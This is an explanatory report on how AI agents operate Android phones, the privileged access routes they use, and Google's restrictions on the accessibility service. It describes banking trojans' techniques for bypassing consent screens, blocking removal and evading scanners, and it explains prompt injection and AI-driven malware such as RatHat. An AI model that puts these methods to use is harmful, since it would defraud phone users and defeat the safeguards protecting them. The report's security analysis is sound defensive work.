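# Who should control the deep phone access that AI agents need

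## What an AI agent needs from a phone's operating system

A phone-operating agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone by reading the screen and acting inside other apps. It can order food, book a ride or send an email, using apps designed for people. To do so it needs privileged access, meaning powers over other apps or the whole device that the operating system withholds from ordinary software. The system withholds these powers because an app that could read and press anything could also empty a bank account. On Android, which Google develops and most phone manufacturers other than Apple use, Google has made much of the decision about which agents get this access, while manufacturers, app developers and users each control part of it. The European Union also took a role in July 2026, when it ordered Google to give rival assistants the access that its own assistant, Gemini,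 has.

### The agent's loop

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a public explanation of the EU order, gives the example of a user who keeps a shopping list in one app and asks an assistant to order everything on it from the local supermarket. The assistant opens the list, reads "milk", switches to the supermarket's app, finds the search box, types, picks a product, adds it to the basket and goes back for the next item.

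An AI agent operates a phone in a loop, which *Mind the Gap* (2026), a security paper on Android agents, divides into observation, reasoning and action. To observe, the agent takes a screenshot. Some agents also fetch the view hierarchy, a structured list of the buttons, labels and text fields on display. An AI model that accepts both images and text then works out the next step. The agent carries it out by tapping at a pair of screen coordinates or by pressing an element it finds by its identifier. Then it takes another screenshot to check that the step worked, for example that the milk is in the shopping basket. This check matters because a pop-up may have covered the button while the model was reasoning.

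*Imagine to Act* (2026) describes a research agent of this kind. At each step the model receives the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running record of progress, and it returns one action. The deployed version has only eight actions, including typing, swiping, pressing a system button such as Home, and ending the task. Eight are enough because app designers have already made everything their apps do possible with a thumb. The agent can therefore use a supermarket's app without the supermarket's cooperation or knowledge, but it can also send a message or confirm a bank transfer with the same eight actions.

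### Where the sandbox stops an ordinary app

An assistant that the user has just downloaded can do almost none of this, because Android isolates every app in a sandbox. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives each app its own user ID and process, and that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. The scheme comes from Unix computers, where user IDs kept people who shared a machine out of each other's files. By default, one app cannot interact with another or read its data. The downloaded assistant can ask Android to launch the supermarket's app, but it cannot then see the search box or type in it.

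Apps get beyond the sandbox through permissions, which come in levels. Google's *Permissions on Android* calls the least risky ones normal permissions, and Android grants them automatically when the user installs the app. Runtime permissions cover more sensitive things, such as location, contacts and the microphone, and the user can refuse them when prompted. Special permissions, most of which the user switches on in a separate part of the settings, cover a few especially powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps.

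No prompt lets a user grant certain other permissions to a downloaded app. Android gives a signature permission only to software signed with the same certificate as the operating system or the app that defined the permission. A signing certificate cryptographically identifies who built a piece of software, and on a finished phone, the manufacturer signs the system. Some reserved permissions are also open to privileged apps, which the manufacturer preinstalls in a protected folder. The manufacturer lists these permissions in a configuration file, and since Android 9 it has had to grant or deny each one explicitly. A phone with a gap in its list does not start, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*. Google's compatibility rules for Android phones, in the Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions*, allow manufacturers to give privileged permissions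 only to preinstalled apps that are on the list.

Tapping inside other apps is one of the reserved capabilities. Users can't grant an app permission to read and press everything through the ordinary prompts, so agents get this access in other ways.

### Six routes past the sandbox

A downloaded app can get the broadest access through the accessibility service, an Android component for screen readers and other tools that help people with disabilities. Google's developer reference page, *AccessibilityService*, describes its powers. The service runs in the background and receives a notice when the user presses a button, edits text or opens a window. It can also fetch the contents of other apps' windows as a tree of elements, take screenshots, send gestures to the touch screen and press Back or Home, so this one component covers the whole agent loop. Only the user can start it, by turning it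 on in the device settings.

Screen capture lets an agent see the screen but not control it. An app can record the whole display or, since Android 14, a single app's window, but according to Google's *Media projection*, the app must get the user's consent before each session. Recent versions of Android show a prominent marker in the status bar during capture and end the session when the screen locks. An agent with only this access could watch the user shop and give advice, but the user would still do all the tapping.

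INJECT_EVENTS is the system permission for input injection across apps, in which software produces taps, swipes or keystrokes as if a person had made them. Any app could once inject input into its own windows without it, but Pradhan's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, a change to Android's source code, required this signature permission for that too. The system and the shell, the command line that developers use, both hold it. A manufacturer can also grant it to a preinstalled assistant. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153 phone works this way. The permission doesn't let an agent see the screen, so an agent that relies on it needs a separate way to do that.

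A newer method lets an agent read and operate apps in a separate virtual window. In Google's *Android Computer Control*, a preinstalled assistant opens a supermarket's app on a virtual display in the background, captures what appears there, and sends taps, swipes and text to the app. The user can do something else on the real screen meanwhile. The assistant needs both a privileged permission and the user's consent.

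Researchers mostly use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer debugging connection through which a computer sends commands to a phone. The user first has to enable debugging in a settings menu that Android hides by default, according to Portland Community College's *Android Debug Bridge*, a copy of an older Google manual. Because the shell holds the INJECT_EVENTS permission, the computer can then tap anywhere on the screen. The computer can also control the phone without using the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), agents are told not to look at the screen or touch it, and instead query databases, read and write files and call system services. This works well in a laboratory but poorly for someone who wants an agent to order groceries.

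Unlike these routes, structured app actions work only if the supermarket has prepared for them. They are functions that an app chooses to expose so that an agent can call them without using the screen. Android's version is called AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and passes them to the list app's function for adding items. It sees only what the functions return. If the supermarket offers no function for placing an order, the agent cannot place one this way. As of May 2026, Google was still testing the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini with a closed group.

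| Route | What the agent sees | What it can do | Who opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Text and controls in other apps, screenshots | Tap, swipe, type, press Back or Home | User, in settings |
| Screen capture | Pictures of the display or of one app | Nothing | User, each session |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Nothing | Tap, swipe and type in any window | Device maker |
| Virtual window | Pictures of the chosen apps | Tap, swipe and type in those apps | Platform owner and device maker, then user |
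| Debugging connection | Screen, many files and settings | Tap anywhere, run commands | User, in a hidden menu |
| Structured app actions | What each function returns | Only what the app exposes | App developer and platform owner |

### Who can open or close them

The platform owner, the company that controls the operating system, has the most say. On Android, that is Google, which designs all these routes and sets the permission level each requires, so it can narrow any of them in the next version. The device maker, which sells the phones and decides which preinstalled software gets system permissions, works within that design. But it can still give its own agent INJECT_EVENTS by signing the agent as part of the system.

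An app store can refuse to distribute an app, but it cannot change what Android allows. Google Play's rules prohibit ordinary apps from using the accessibility service to plan and carry out actions autonomously, although Android would run such apps. Users can avoid the store's check by sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the official store. Because Google runs both the store and the operating system, it can add restrictions in one to cover gaps in the other.

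App developers can partly shield their own screens. A banking app can block screenshots of a window by marking it as secure. Guardsquare's *How Does Android 15 Protect Against Screen Spying?*, from a company that sells app protection, adds that since Android 15 an app can detect when something is recording it, and that the system keeps windows containing passwords out of recordings. These defences apply to images of the screen, and marking a window as secure does not stop an accessibility service from reading the window's tree of elements. With structured actions, the developer chooses which functions to offer and can switch them off, but has less control over who calls them. Android allows only trusted, system-privileged callers, and Google's *android.app.appfunctions* states that from the version code-named Cinnamon Bun onward, a function will no longer receive the identity of the agent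 calling it. The supermarket could not then accept requests from one company's assistant and refuse another's.

Users make the final decision on most access routes. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found a "Screen automation" setting with three choices: always allow, ask every time, and don't allow. Such choices may offer limited protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop weighing them, and a tendency to grant more access than a task needs. On work phones, the employer can decide instead, for example by listing which apps may use the accessibility service.

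A regulator can compel the company that controls this access to provide it. In July 2026, the European Commission issued such an order to Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which obliges designated large platforms to give rivals access to certain features. The order covers both the virtual window and structured app actions. Google may still set privacy and security conditions, and independent bodies will join Google in checking whether a service meets them.

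Apple's iOS, the iPhone's operating system, gives outside developers much less access than Android does. It shows users similar permission prompts, and an app can record the screen with their consent. Apps can also expose structured actions to Siri, Apple's assistant, through the App Intents framework. But iOS has no counterpart to Android's accessibility service, so a downloaded assistant has no general way to read and press the controls of other apps. And because Apple makes both the phone and the operating system, no separate device maker can grant an agent reserved permissions.

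### One set of powers, several purposes

An AI agent needs nearly the same powers as a screen reader or a banking trojan (malware that poses as a harmless app), so the type of permission an app requests does not reveal what the app is for. A screen reader reads out a supermarket app's controls to a blind user and presses the one the user picks. An agent ordering milk reads and presses the same controls, and a banking trojan reads the controls of a bank's app and presses "confirm". MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that password managers legitimately fill in text fields by one of the methods it lists for malicious apps.

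This is why Google Play's rules depend on an app's purpose. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* allows an app to use the service autonomously if its main purpose is to support people with disabilities. A voice assistant for the general public does not qualify, even if it would help some users who have trouble moving their hands. Android would give both apps the same access, so Google tells them apart by asking developers to fill in a declaration and supply a video of the app in use. This method is less reliable when developers are dishonest.

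The judgement is even harder for a general agent, because its purpose changes with every request. The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its job requires. That works for a torch app, which clearly doesn't need the user's contacts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that the principle fits AI agents poorly, because a single model can perform many functions and nobody can list in advance what it will need. It names phone-use agents among the hard cases. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes tying permissions to the task, so that access for the grocery order would end when the order was complete.

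An agent can go wrong because of what it reads, even if its developer and user are honest. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the agent will process, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no malware or permissions on the phone because the agent already has access. Even a thorough check of the agent's purpose before installation cannot catch an instruction that arrives later.

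## How banking trojans exploit Android's accessibility service

A banking trojan attack is harder to start than a prompt injection, because the criminal has to get software onto the victim's phone and then get the victim to turn on the accessibility service for it. MITRE's catalogue entry *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017, last updated May 2026) lists eight malware families that work this way. GodFather, for example, copied one-time codes from Google's authenticator app, and Chameleon switched phones from biometric authentication to a PIN.

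### The Cloak and Dagger experiment

*Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 paper by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, showed that an attacker could get this access without the user noticing. Their test app used two permissions, one for the accessibility service and one for drawing overlays, which are windows placed on top of other apps. An app that can only draw overlays can cover a login screen with a fake one, but it cannot complete the real login, so the user soon notices that something is wrong. An app with the accessibility service can press buttons, but the user sees it happen unless the app can also cover the screen with a harmless-looking overlay.

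Users had to accept a warning before Android would turn on the accessibility service, but Google Play automatically granted the overlay permission to the apps it installed. The researchers used the overlay permission to obtain the accessibility permission.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 people at a research institution, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and administrative staff. Each participant opened what looked like a tutorial and pressed "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK". The tutorial was an overlay with holes in it, and the buttons showing through the holes belonged to Android's settings. Those three taps turned on the accessibility service. A video of about 20 seconds then covered the screen while the app installed a second, more dangerous app and gave it every permission. In another task, participants logged in to Facebook with a test account, and the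 app stole the password. Everyone also did both tasks without an attack, in random order, for comparison.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack, although two noticed glitches during the Facebook login that came from a bug in the prototype. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and handed over the phone, no participant could work out what had happened. One found the second app, which posed as "Google Parental Control", but took it for part of the system. Only five could correctly explain what the accessibility service was. A sample this small gives little indication of how often the trick would work on the public, but there is no obvious reason to expect the public to do better than university staff.

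Fratantonio and colleagues also looked for legitimate uses of the service. Among 4,455 top apps on Google Play, they found 24 that used it, none designed purely for people with disabilities. Most were password managers, antivirus programs and similar tools, and several had more than a hundred million users. So by 2017 the service had already become a general way for apps to get around the sandbox, and Google could not restrict it to apps for people with disabilities without breaking popular products.

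### A fraud from lure to transfer

Real trojans are usually cruder than the experiment. They ask the user to turn on the accessibility service and lie about the reason. *Klopatra* (2025), by the fraud-detection company Cleafy, analyzes one such trojan, which a Turkish-speaking group was using against bank customers in Spain and Italy.

The victim first installs "Mobdro Pro IP TV + VPN", an app that promises television channels. Pirated streaming apps make good bait because people who want them expect to download them from outside Google Play. This first app exists only to get permission to install other apps. When the user agrees, it installs the trojan, which then requests access to the accessibility service.

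With the service on, Klopatra can record what the user types and read what the screen shows, including bank balances and private messages. One-time codes that the bank sends by text message offer little protection, because they arrive on the same phone. Klopatra also keeps a list of financial apps. When the user opens one, the trojan downloads a fake version of its login page from the criminals' server and displays it over the real one, so the user enters their username and password into the fake page.

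Klopatra then gives itself more permissions by pressing "Allow" on Android's usual prompts. These prompts only protect the user if a person answers them, so one bad decision about the accessibility service makes the later prompts worthless. Klopatra also exempts itself from battery saving, so that Android does not shut it down, and may try to remove security apps. If the user tries to open the settings page where they could uninstall it, the trojan can press Back.

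A human operator makes the transfer, preferably at night, when the victim is asleep and the phone is charging. The trojan checks that conditions are right, then turns the display black so that the phone seems to be off or locked while the operator unlocks it with the stolen PIN or pattern, opens the bank's app and sends the money. Cleafy found notes operators had left about individual victims. One appears to record a Z-shaped unlock pattern and an attempt to transfer €7,000. It also contains a swear word, which suggests that the transfer failed.

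### What 9,850 samples showed

*DVa*, a 2024 USENIX Security conference paper by Xu, Yao and colleagues, is the broadest study of this malware. It draws on 9,850 apps collected between August and December 2022 from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Every app requested the accessibility service, and at least five antivirus engines had flagged each one as malicious.

Malware of this kind is hard to study because much of it does nothing suspicious until it finds a banking app it can attack, and only then downloads the code to do so. The researchers therefore built a tool, DVa, that made about 37,000 popular apps appear to be installed on the test phone and imitated the notices Android sends when a user opens one of them. This caused the malware to load its attack code, and DVa traced which parts of the screen the code looked for and which buttons it pressed. To check the tool,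 the researchers analyzed 20 samples by hand. DVa found 206 of the 220 targets in them.

In the full collection, 4,291 samples targeted 215 different apps, 159 of them banking apps. Of the samples with known targets, 83% attacked at least one bank. About 70% also attacked authenticator apps, which generate codes meant to protect an account even after someone steals its password. The tool found new behaviour even in Cerberus, a trojan analysts had already studied extensively. On phones with any of 12 apps, including the American banking app Chime, Cerberus downloaded extra code that could fill in and send a transfer without a human operator.

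The count of 215 is probably too low, because 4,614 of the samples without known targets had lost contact with the servers that would have sent them their targets. But some of the collection was not banking malware. The researchers manually examined ten of the remaining samples, and six were utilities, such as file managers, that misused the service without targeting any particular app.

The study also found that consent was very hard to withdraw. About 92% of the samples could stop the user from turning off the accessibility service, generally by pressing Back or Home as soon as the relevant settings page opened. A similar share could block their own removal, and 89% could disable the phone's built-in protection, such as Play Protect, Google's malware scanner.

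To see whether newer versions of Android would have helped, Xu and colleagues ran 14 of the samples on Android 9 and on Android 13 with the latest security patch. They counted 42 harmful behaviours on Android 9 and 28, or 67% as many, on Android 13. The number fell only because four samples had code incompatible with Android 13 and failed to install. Play Protect at first blocked eight of the other ten, but a trivial change to each file got them past it, and all the harmful behaviours of the ten then worked as they had on Android 9. Adding an experimental defence from other researchers, which restricted what an accessibility service could do with the information it received, reduced the number of harmful behaviours to 17.

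Fourteen samples are too few for the percentages to mean much. The study also assumed that the user had already granted access, so it did not measure how well Android stops people from granting it. The study does show that, on the phones tested, Android did little to limit a malicious service after the user had turned it on.

### The record up to 2026

Android and its malware have changed since those samples appeared. Since Android 14, app developers can hide sensitive parts of a screen from services that Google has not approved as accessibility tools. Google has also made it harder for apps to get access to the accessibility service. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes the strictest limits, which apply to users who turn on a special protection mode.

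Criminals have found ways around some of Android's restrictions on accessibility access. DroidLock, which the security company Zimperium found in a campaign against Spanish users, uses two apps because installing the second from the first gets around one of these restrictions. Once the user turns on the accessibility service, DroidLock approves its own access to text messages, contacts, call logs and audio. It can change the PIN to lock the owner out, and it displays a ransom demand with a 24-hour deadline. It can also erase the phone, though it does not encrypt files as ordinary ransomware does.

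Criminals can also rent a trojan instead of writing one. Cleafy's *Albiriox Exposed* (2025) reports that Russian-speaking developers offered Albiriox for $650 a month, later $720. It came with a list of more than 400 financial and cryptocurrency apps to attack, and an early customer spread it in Austria through a fake app for the discount supermarket Penny. ThaiCERT's *New Android Malware “Rokarolla” Targets Financial Applications and Cryptocurrency Wallets* (2026) describes a trojan that targets more than 217 apps and tells users it needs the accessibility service to verify their identity. Muncaster's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (2026) describes another. These figures count intended targets, and some of the listed apps may have no victims.

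Some trojans now use AI models themselves. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that ArcticRAT uses the model Grok to pick out security codes from stolen messages. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) explains that RatHat, instead of following a fixed script, gives an AI model the tree of elements on the screen and has it choose where to tap or scroll. RatHat also uses its accessibility access to open Android's debugging connection without a computer attached, which takes it outside the sandbox. It is in effect an AI agent that operates the phone for a thief. Yet most of what it does still depends on someone sideloading an app and turning on the accessibility service.

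Figures for the damage are local and count different things. The best recent figure for losses comes from Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, which received more than 100 reports between September and 21 November 2026 of money leaving online bank accounts without the owners' knowledge. Losses exceeded NT$17.42 million, a little over half a million US dollars. The reports involved customers of 18 banks, a securities firm and three electronic payment companies, according to 周 (2026) in *黃果、紅果假追劇App藏木馬！睡夢中也能盜存款 刑事局拆解手法*. Police examined some of the victims' phones and found a trojan that had come with a fake app for watching short dramas.

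The method in Taiwan closely resembled Klopatra's. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) describes a fake Google Play update, followed by tutorial screens that kept reappearing until the user turned on the accessibility service. According to the Taiwanese news report *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬* (張, 2026), the trojan then took 12 kinds of permission within tens of seconds. It could read one-time codes and delete the messages that contained them. The loss figure may include thefts by other means, since some victims' accounts had been opened from unknown devices, and it excludes unreported thefts.

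In September 2025, Cleafy estimated that Klopatra had infected more than 3,000 phones. It based that total on the sequential numbers that the criminals' servers assigned to new infections, so the count may include phones that are no longer connected to those servers. Cleafy's separate estimates for the three main servers add up to only about 1,600.

### Why a bank cannot easily tell who is tapping

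A transfer made this way looks much like any other to the bank, because it comes from the customer's own phone, through the bank's genuine app, with the right password and one-time code. Cleafy calls this on-device fraud and says it gets past checks designed to catch a thief who logs in from somewhere else.

The app on the phone has little more information, since an accessibility service's press imitates the user's. When a bank's app blocks screenshots, Albiriox's operators can switch from screen video to a view built from the accessibility service's list of on-screen elements.

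Bank apps commonly look for suspicious accessibility services and warn the customer or refuse to run. But refusing every service the bank does not recognise would also shut out disabled customers. Xu and colleagues describe a compromise used by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its app displays a message that accessibility services cannot interact with, asking the user to shake the phone to approve an untrusted service. Software that can press on-screen buttons cannot do this. Developers can also hide only the most sensitive fields from untrusted services, though few seem to do so. Of 11 leading authenticator apps that the researchers tested on Android 14, only two hid their codes.

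Malware can also interfere with a banking app's check for suspicious accessibility services. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines FjordPhantom, malware that runs the genuine bank app inside an environment the criminals control and intercepts this check. The researchers put 83 banking apps from seven Asian countries and territories into a similar environment and counted the 36 that kept running as vulnerable. This is a broad definition, because the researchers did not go on to steal anything. Some of them also work for Promon, a company that sells protection against such attacks. But when an app runs normally in such an environment, the information it gets about the phone is unreliable.

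Banks in Hong Kong seem to have prevented some of these thefts without having to detect whether the user or malware pressed a button. In February 2024 they began restricting their apps on phones with suspicious software. That October, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority wrote that banks had reported no new cases of malware manipulating their apps since the restrictions began, compared with more than 30 in 2023, according to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft*. The numbers are small and cover only a few months, and criminals may have moved to easier targets.

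An AI agent that pays a bill through the accessibility service reaches the bank's app by the same route as Klopatra. A bank whose checks reject unfamiliar services will therefore probably reject the agent too, even if the customer chose it and wants the bill paid.

### Consent obtained by deception

In Cleafy's account, the Klopatra trojan operated other apps through Android's accessibility service, which worked as designed. Nothing in the account depends on a flaw in Android's code that Google could patch, and a patch that removed the ability to operate other apps would also take it from screen readers.

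The two kinds of deception need different remedies. In the *Cloak and Dagger* experiment, users did not know they were granting anything, which better protection of the settings screen could prevent. Victims of Klopatra and the Taiwanese trojan pressed the switch themselves because an app had given them a false reason to. A clearer warning might stop some of them, but others will want the television channels and will have a tutorial in which the criminals tell them to ignore the warning.

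An honest maker of AI agents that rely on the accessibility service has to give users almost the same instructions as a banking trojan does: open the settings, find the app, turn on the service and accept the warning. The maker gives a true reason for this, but users have no good way to check it. If millions of people learned to do this for their assistants, fake assistants would probably become a very effective way to trick them.

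The user's consent shows that they want what the app claims to offer, but it doesn't show who made the app or what it will do when they aren't watching. Someone other than the user has to check those things, or limit what the app can do after the user has agreed.

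## How Google restricted the accessibility service, from 2017 to the ban on autonomous agents

Since 2017 Google has limited the accessibility service through its store and through Android itself. The store's reviewers can ask what an app is for, but they see only the apps that developers submit. Android's restrictions also apply to sideloaded apps. In January 2026 Google barred most AI agents in its store from using the service.

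### The 2017 ultimatum

In November 2017 Google emailed developers whose apps used the accessibility service and gave them 30 days to show that the app used it to help people with disabilities or to remove the feature. Developers who did neither risked having their apps removed from the store. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that Google had seemed content with other uses for years, and the email surprised developers. The apps at risk included LastPass, a password manager that used the service to fill in logins, and Tasker, which lets people automate their phones by writing rules.

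The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) objected that the warning did not define "disabilities". The definition mattered for apps like Tasker. According to SecurityWeek's *Google May Allow Innovative Use of Android Accessibility Service*, some people with disabilities used Tasker, although its developer had not designed it specifically for them.

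A security researcher who had demonstrated attacks through the service also doubted the plan. In *Some thoughts on Google's move to restrict accessibility service*, reyammer (2017) expected it to hurt honest companies more than criminals. Honest companies would comply because they needed to stay on Google Play. Criminals would falsely claim that their apps helped people with disabilities, and the researcher could not see how Google would detect this across so many apps. The plan would not affect malware from outside the store. It might also lead honest developers to offer the full versions of their apps on their own websites, which would teach users that installing apps from websites was normal.

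Google offered password managers a replacement for the accessibility service, a set of Autofill functions for filling in forms. But only the newest version of Android included them, and about 0.3% of devices ran that version.

By early December Google had paused the deadline while it evaluated what it called "responsible and innovative uses" of the service. Meanwhile, developers had to tell users why an app needed the service before asking them to turn it on. Rahman (2026), in *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware*, writes that Google quietly backed off and encouraged developers to use narrower functions where Android had them.

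### A label for accessibility tools

In November 2021 Google tried again to restrict the service, but this time it let apps that weren't designed for people with disabilities keep using it. Developers of apps built for Android 12 or later had to declare why they used the service and get Google Play's approval. An app whose main purpose was to support people with disabilities could carry the label isAccessibilityTool in its files. Google accepts screen readers, Braille systems, and switch and voice controls for people with motor impairments, and would also accept tools for people with cognitive impairments. It refuses the label to antivirus programs, automation tools, assistants, password managers and launchers, which are apps that replace the home screen.

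An app without the label must show users a notice describing what data it collects through the service and how it will use that data. The notice must appear during normal use, separately from other privacy notices, and the user must accept it. Labelled apps are exempt, since people who install a screen reader already know why it reads the screen.

The rules made honest apps disclose more, but a dishonest developer could write a false notice. The label at first made little difference on the phone itself. Android 12 began sending users a reminder 24 hours after they turned on an accessibility service, unless Android recognised it as an accessibility tool from a trusted store. That reminder would come too late to stop a trojan like the one in the Taiwanese thefts, which took its permissions within tens of seconds.

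### The ban on call recording

Google then started to ban particular uses of the service. From 11 May 2022, apps in Google Play could no longer use it to record the other person's voice on a phone call. The news site Android Authority explained that Google had removed other ways to record calls over several versions of Android, citing privacy and security. Some developers still had the accessibility service as a workaround.

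NLL Apps, the developer of the phone app ACR Phone, said it had to remove the service from its Google Play version and predicted that no working call recorder would remain in the store. Preinstalled phone apps, including Google's own, were unaffected. Digital Trends pointed out that these apps already had elevated permissions and did not need the workaround.

The ban therefore left only Google and the device makers able to offer call recording. That may be easier to police than recording by any app in the store, but the person on the other end of the call loses the same privacy either way. The later rule on AI agents has a similar effect, because an agent with system permissions does not need the accessibility service.

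### What Android itself blocks

Store rules don't cover apps downloaded from websites, so Google also changed the operating system. Android 13 introduced restricted settings, which grey out the accessibility switch for an app downloaded through a browser and show a message that the setting is unavailable for security reasons. The user can still unlock the switch by opening the app's information page, choosing "allow restricted settings" from a menu and confirming with the phone's lock. Rahman found that Android did not tell users about this option, but criminals can explain it in a tutorial.

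Android decides which apps to restrict based on how they were installed. App stores generally use one installation method, while browsers and messaging apps hand the file to the system's installer. Google told Rahman's employer, the device-management company Esper, that it had designed the restriction to spare app stores, including ones that users had sideloaded. But as Esper later explained, a harmless-looking first app can use the stores' method to install a trojan and avoid the restriction. DroidLock uses two apps for the same purpose.

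The block also affected legitimate apps. Android restricts access to notifications in the same way as the accessibility service, and a bug report, *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+*, describes how this affected Gadgetbridge, an app that works with smartwatches. Users could let its Bangle.js version read their notifications if they installed it from Google Play, but not if they installed it from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps.

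For Android 15, Google prepared a stricter check called Enhanced Confirmation Mode. According to Android Authority, an app would escape restrictions only if a trusted installer had installed it and it did not come from a downloaded or local file, which would close the gap. But Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (September 2024) reported that Google did not seem to have deployed the check yet. Android 15 did expand the list of restricted settings to include drawing over other apps, reading text messages, tracking which apps a person uses, and locking or wiping the device. Manufacturers must keep the restrictions on by default, but must also let users lift them for an individual app.

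These restrictions make the accessibility service harder to turn on, while accessibilityDataSensitive, an Android 14 protection for sensitive parts of the screen, limits a service that is already running. It stops unlabelled services from reading or pressing anything it covers, so a bank can protect both the account balance and the "confirm" button. Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property*, a reference page for programmers, dates it to Android 14, although Google later promoted it as an Android 16 defence. An engineer at Revolut, a financial app, said that the company had built its own protection and could now gradually replace it.

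This control works only if app developers use it, and few of the authenticator apps that Xu and colleagues tested used it. Google has since made it automatic in apps that already use an older defence against deceptive overlays.

Android recognises an accessibility tool by a label that the app's own developer sets, so a malicious app can claim it falsely. Google says that its store rejects apps that do this and that its Play Protect scanner blocks them on phones. A sideloaded trojan bypasses the store, which leaves mainly the scanner, and Xu and colleagues evaded that with trivial changes to each file.

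The strictest control appeared in early 2026. It applies only to people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional security mode that Google introduced with Android 16. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes trying to turn on the accessibility service for dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups. The second beta of Android 17 blocked this, while Android 16 still allowed it. The new version also withdraws access that an unlabelled app already has, and users can restore it only by turning off Advanced Protection. Malwarebytes and Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* both call the version Android 17.2, apparently a mistake for Beta 2. Android Authority expected the finished Android 17 to include the block.

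Assistants are among the apps that lose access, according to The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026). This block is a much stronger defence against trojans than a menu option that a tutorial can explain. It probably protects few people, though, because those cautious enough to turn on Advanced Protection are not the most likely to install a pirated television app.

### The ban on autonomous agents

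Google's *Policy announcement* (2025), published on 30 October, brought AI agents under the store's rules. Google's *Policy Deadlines* lists 28 January 2026 as the date for the change. The policy, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, bars developers from requesting the accessibility service for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". This ban appears directly below the one on call recording.

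The change was a new rule for developers with an agent in the store, although Google said it would "clarify and reinforce our existing rules". Older versions of those rules do not support Google's description very well. In November 2024, Google's online policy banned call recording and deceptive uses but did not mention autonomy. In February 2025, Google's help page for developers had no guidance on automation. Even the October announcement lists the change under updated policies, separately from clarifications that leave enforcement unchanged.

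Google's stated reasons are that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and deceive users by acting without their knowledge or consent. But the 2024 policy already prohibited all three, whether or not an AI model chose the action. The new rule also bans agents that do none of these things and carry out exactly what their users asked.

A better argument for the ban, which Google does not make, is that a review before installation cannot show what an agent will do after it reads a malicious email. Google's reviewers can at least apply a rule that refuses all autonomous agents.

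A developer could argue that the rule allows an agent that waits for the user to give it a task. The rule joins initiating, planning and executing with "and", and such an agent does not initiate anything on its own.

That argument would be weak, because the help page also requires any automation to have "a narrow and clearly understood purpose", which a general agent lacks. The page does allow automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, in the form "if X happens, do Y".

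The help page exempts accessibility tools from the ban only when their autonomy serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. The policy's list of banned uses does not include this exemption, but refers developers to the help page for details. A company building an autonomous tool for disabled people therefore relies on Google's guidance for its exemption, rather than on the policy itself.

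### Three apps under the rule

A Tasker user might write a macro that opens a map app and presses "Drive home" whenever the phone connects to the car. Google Play allows this because a person chose every step and the macro does the same thing every time. Tasker's developer must still file the declaration, show the notice and use a narrower function wherever Android has one.

If a language model reads an incoming message and picks which button to press, the script is no longer fixed, so the rule forbids it. Google's wording could either allow or forbid a macro that a model writes once and the user saves, because the macro's behaviour is fixed but no person wrote it.

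A general voice assistant does not qualify for the exemption, even if it helps someone with a motor impairment. Google's help page already excluded such assistants from the label in February 2025, when the main consequences were more paperwork and a notice. Since January 2026, these assistants also may not plan their own actions. They can probably still press a button that the user names, because each command leads to one fixed action. But they may not respond to "order my usual groceries" by working through the supermarket's app. A user who can't use their hands would have to speak every step, from opening the search box to confirming the order.

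An AI agent built for blind users could complete the whole order. To get the label, its developer must tell Google which disabilities the app serves and who its target users are. Google also expects the store description to make the app's purpose obvious. Describing the supermarket's offers and buying the chosen ones would fit that purpose well, but trading shares overnight would be harder to justify.

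The exemption does not make this agent safer than the general assistant. It might run on the same AI model and be vulnerable to the same prompt injection. It could also read and press controls that banks hide from unlabelled services, keep its access under Advanced Protection, and skip the notice to users. Google accepts more risk here because blind people have fewer other ways to use a phone. That is a reasonable basis for an exception, but it also creates a strong incentive to obtain the label dishonestly.

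### Disabled users and automation developers

The exemption protects apps that Google recognises as accessibility tools, but people with disabilities also rely on ordinary software, as they did with Tasker in 2017. A mainstream assistant may suit someone with a motor impairment better than a specialist one, since it has more users to pay for its development. Under Google's rules, an app qualifies as an accessibility tool only if its primary purpose is to support people with disabilities, so an assistant made for the general public doesn't qualify, however well it serves them.

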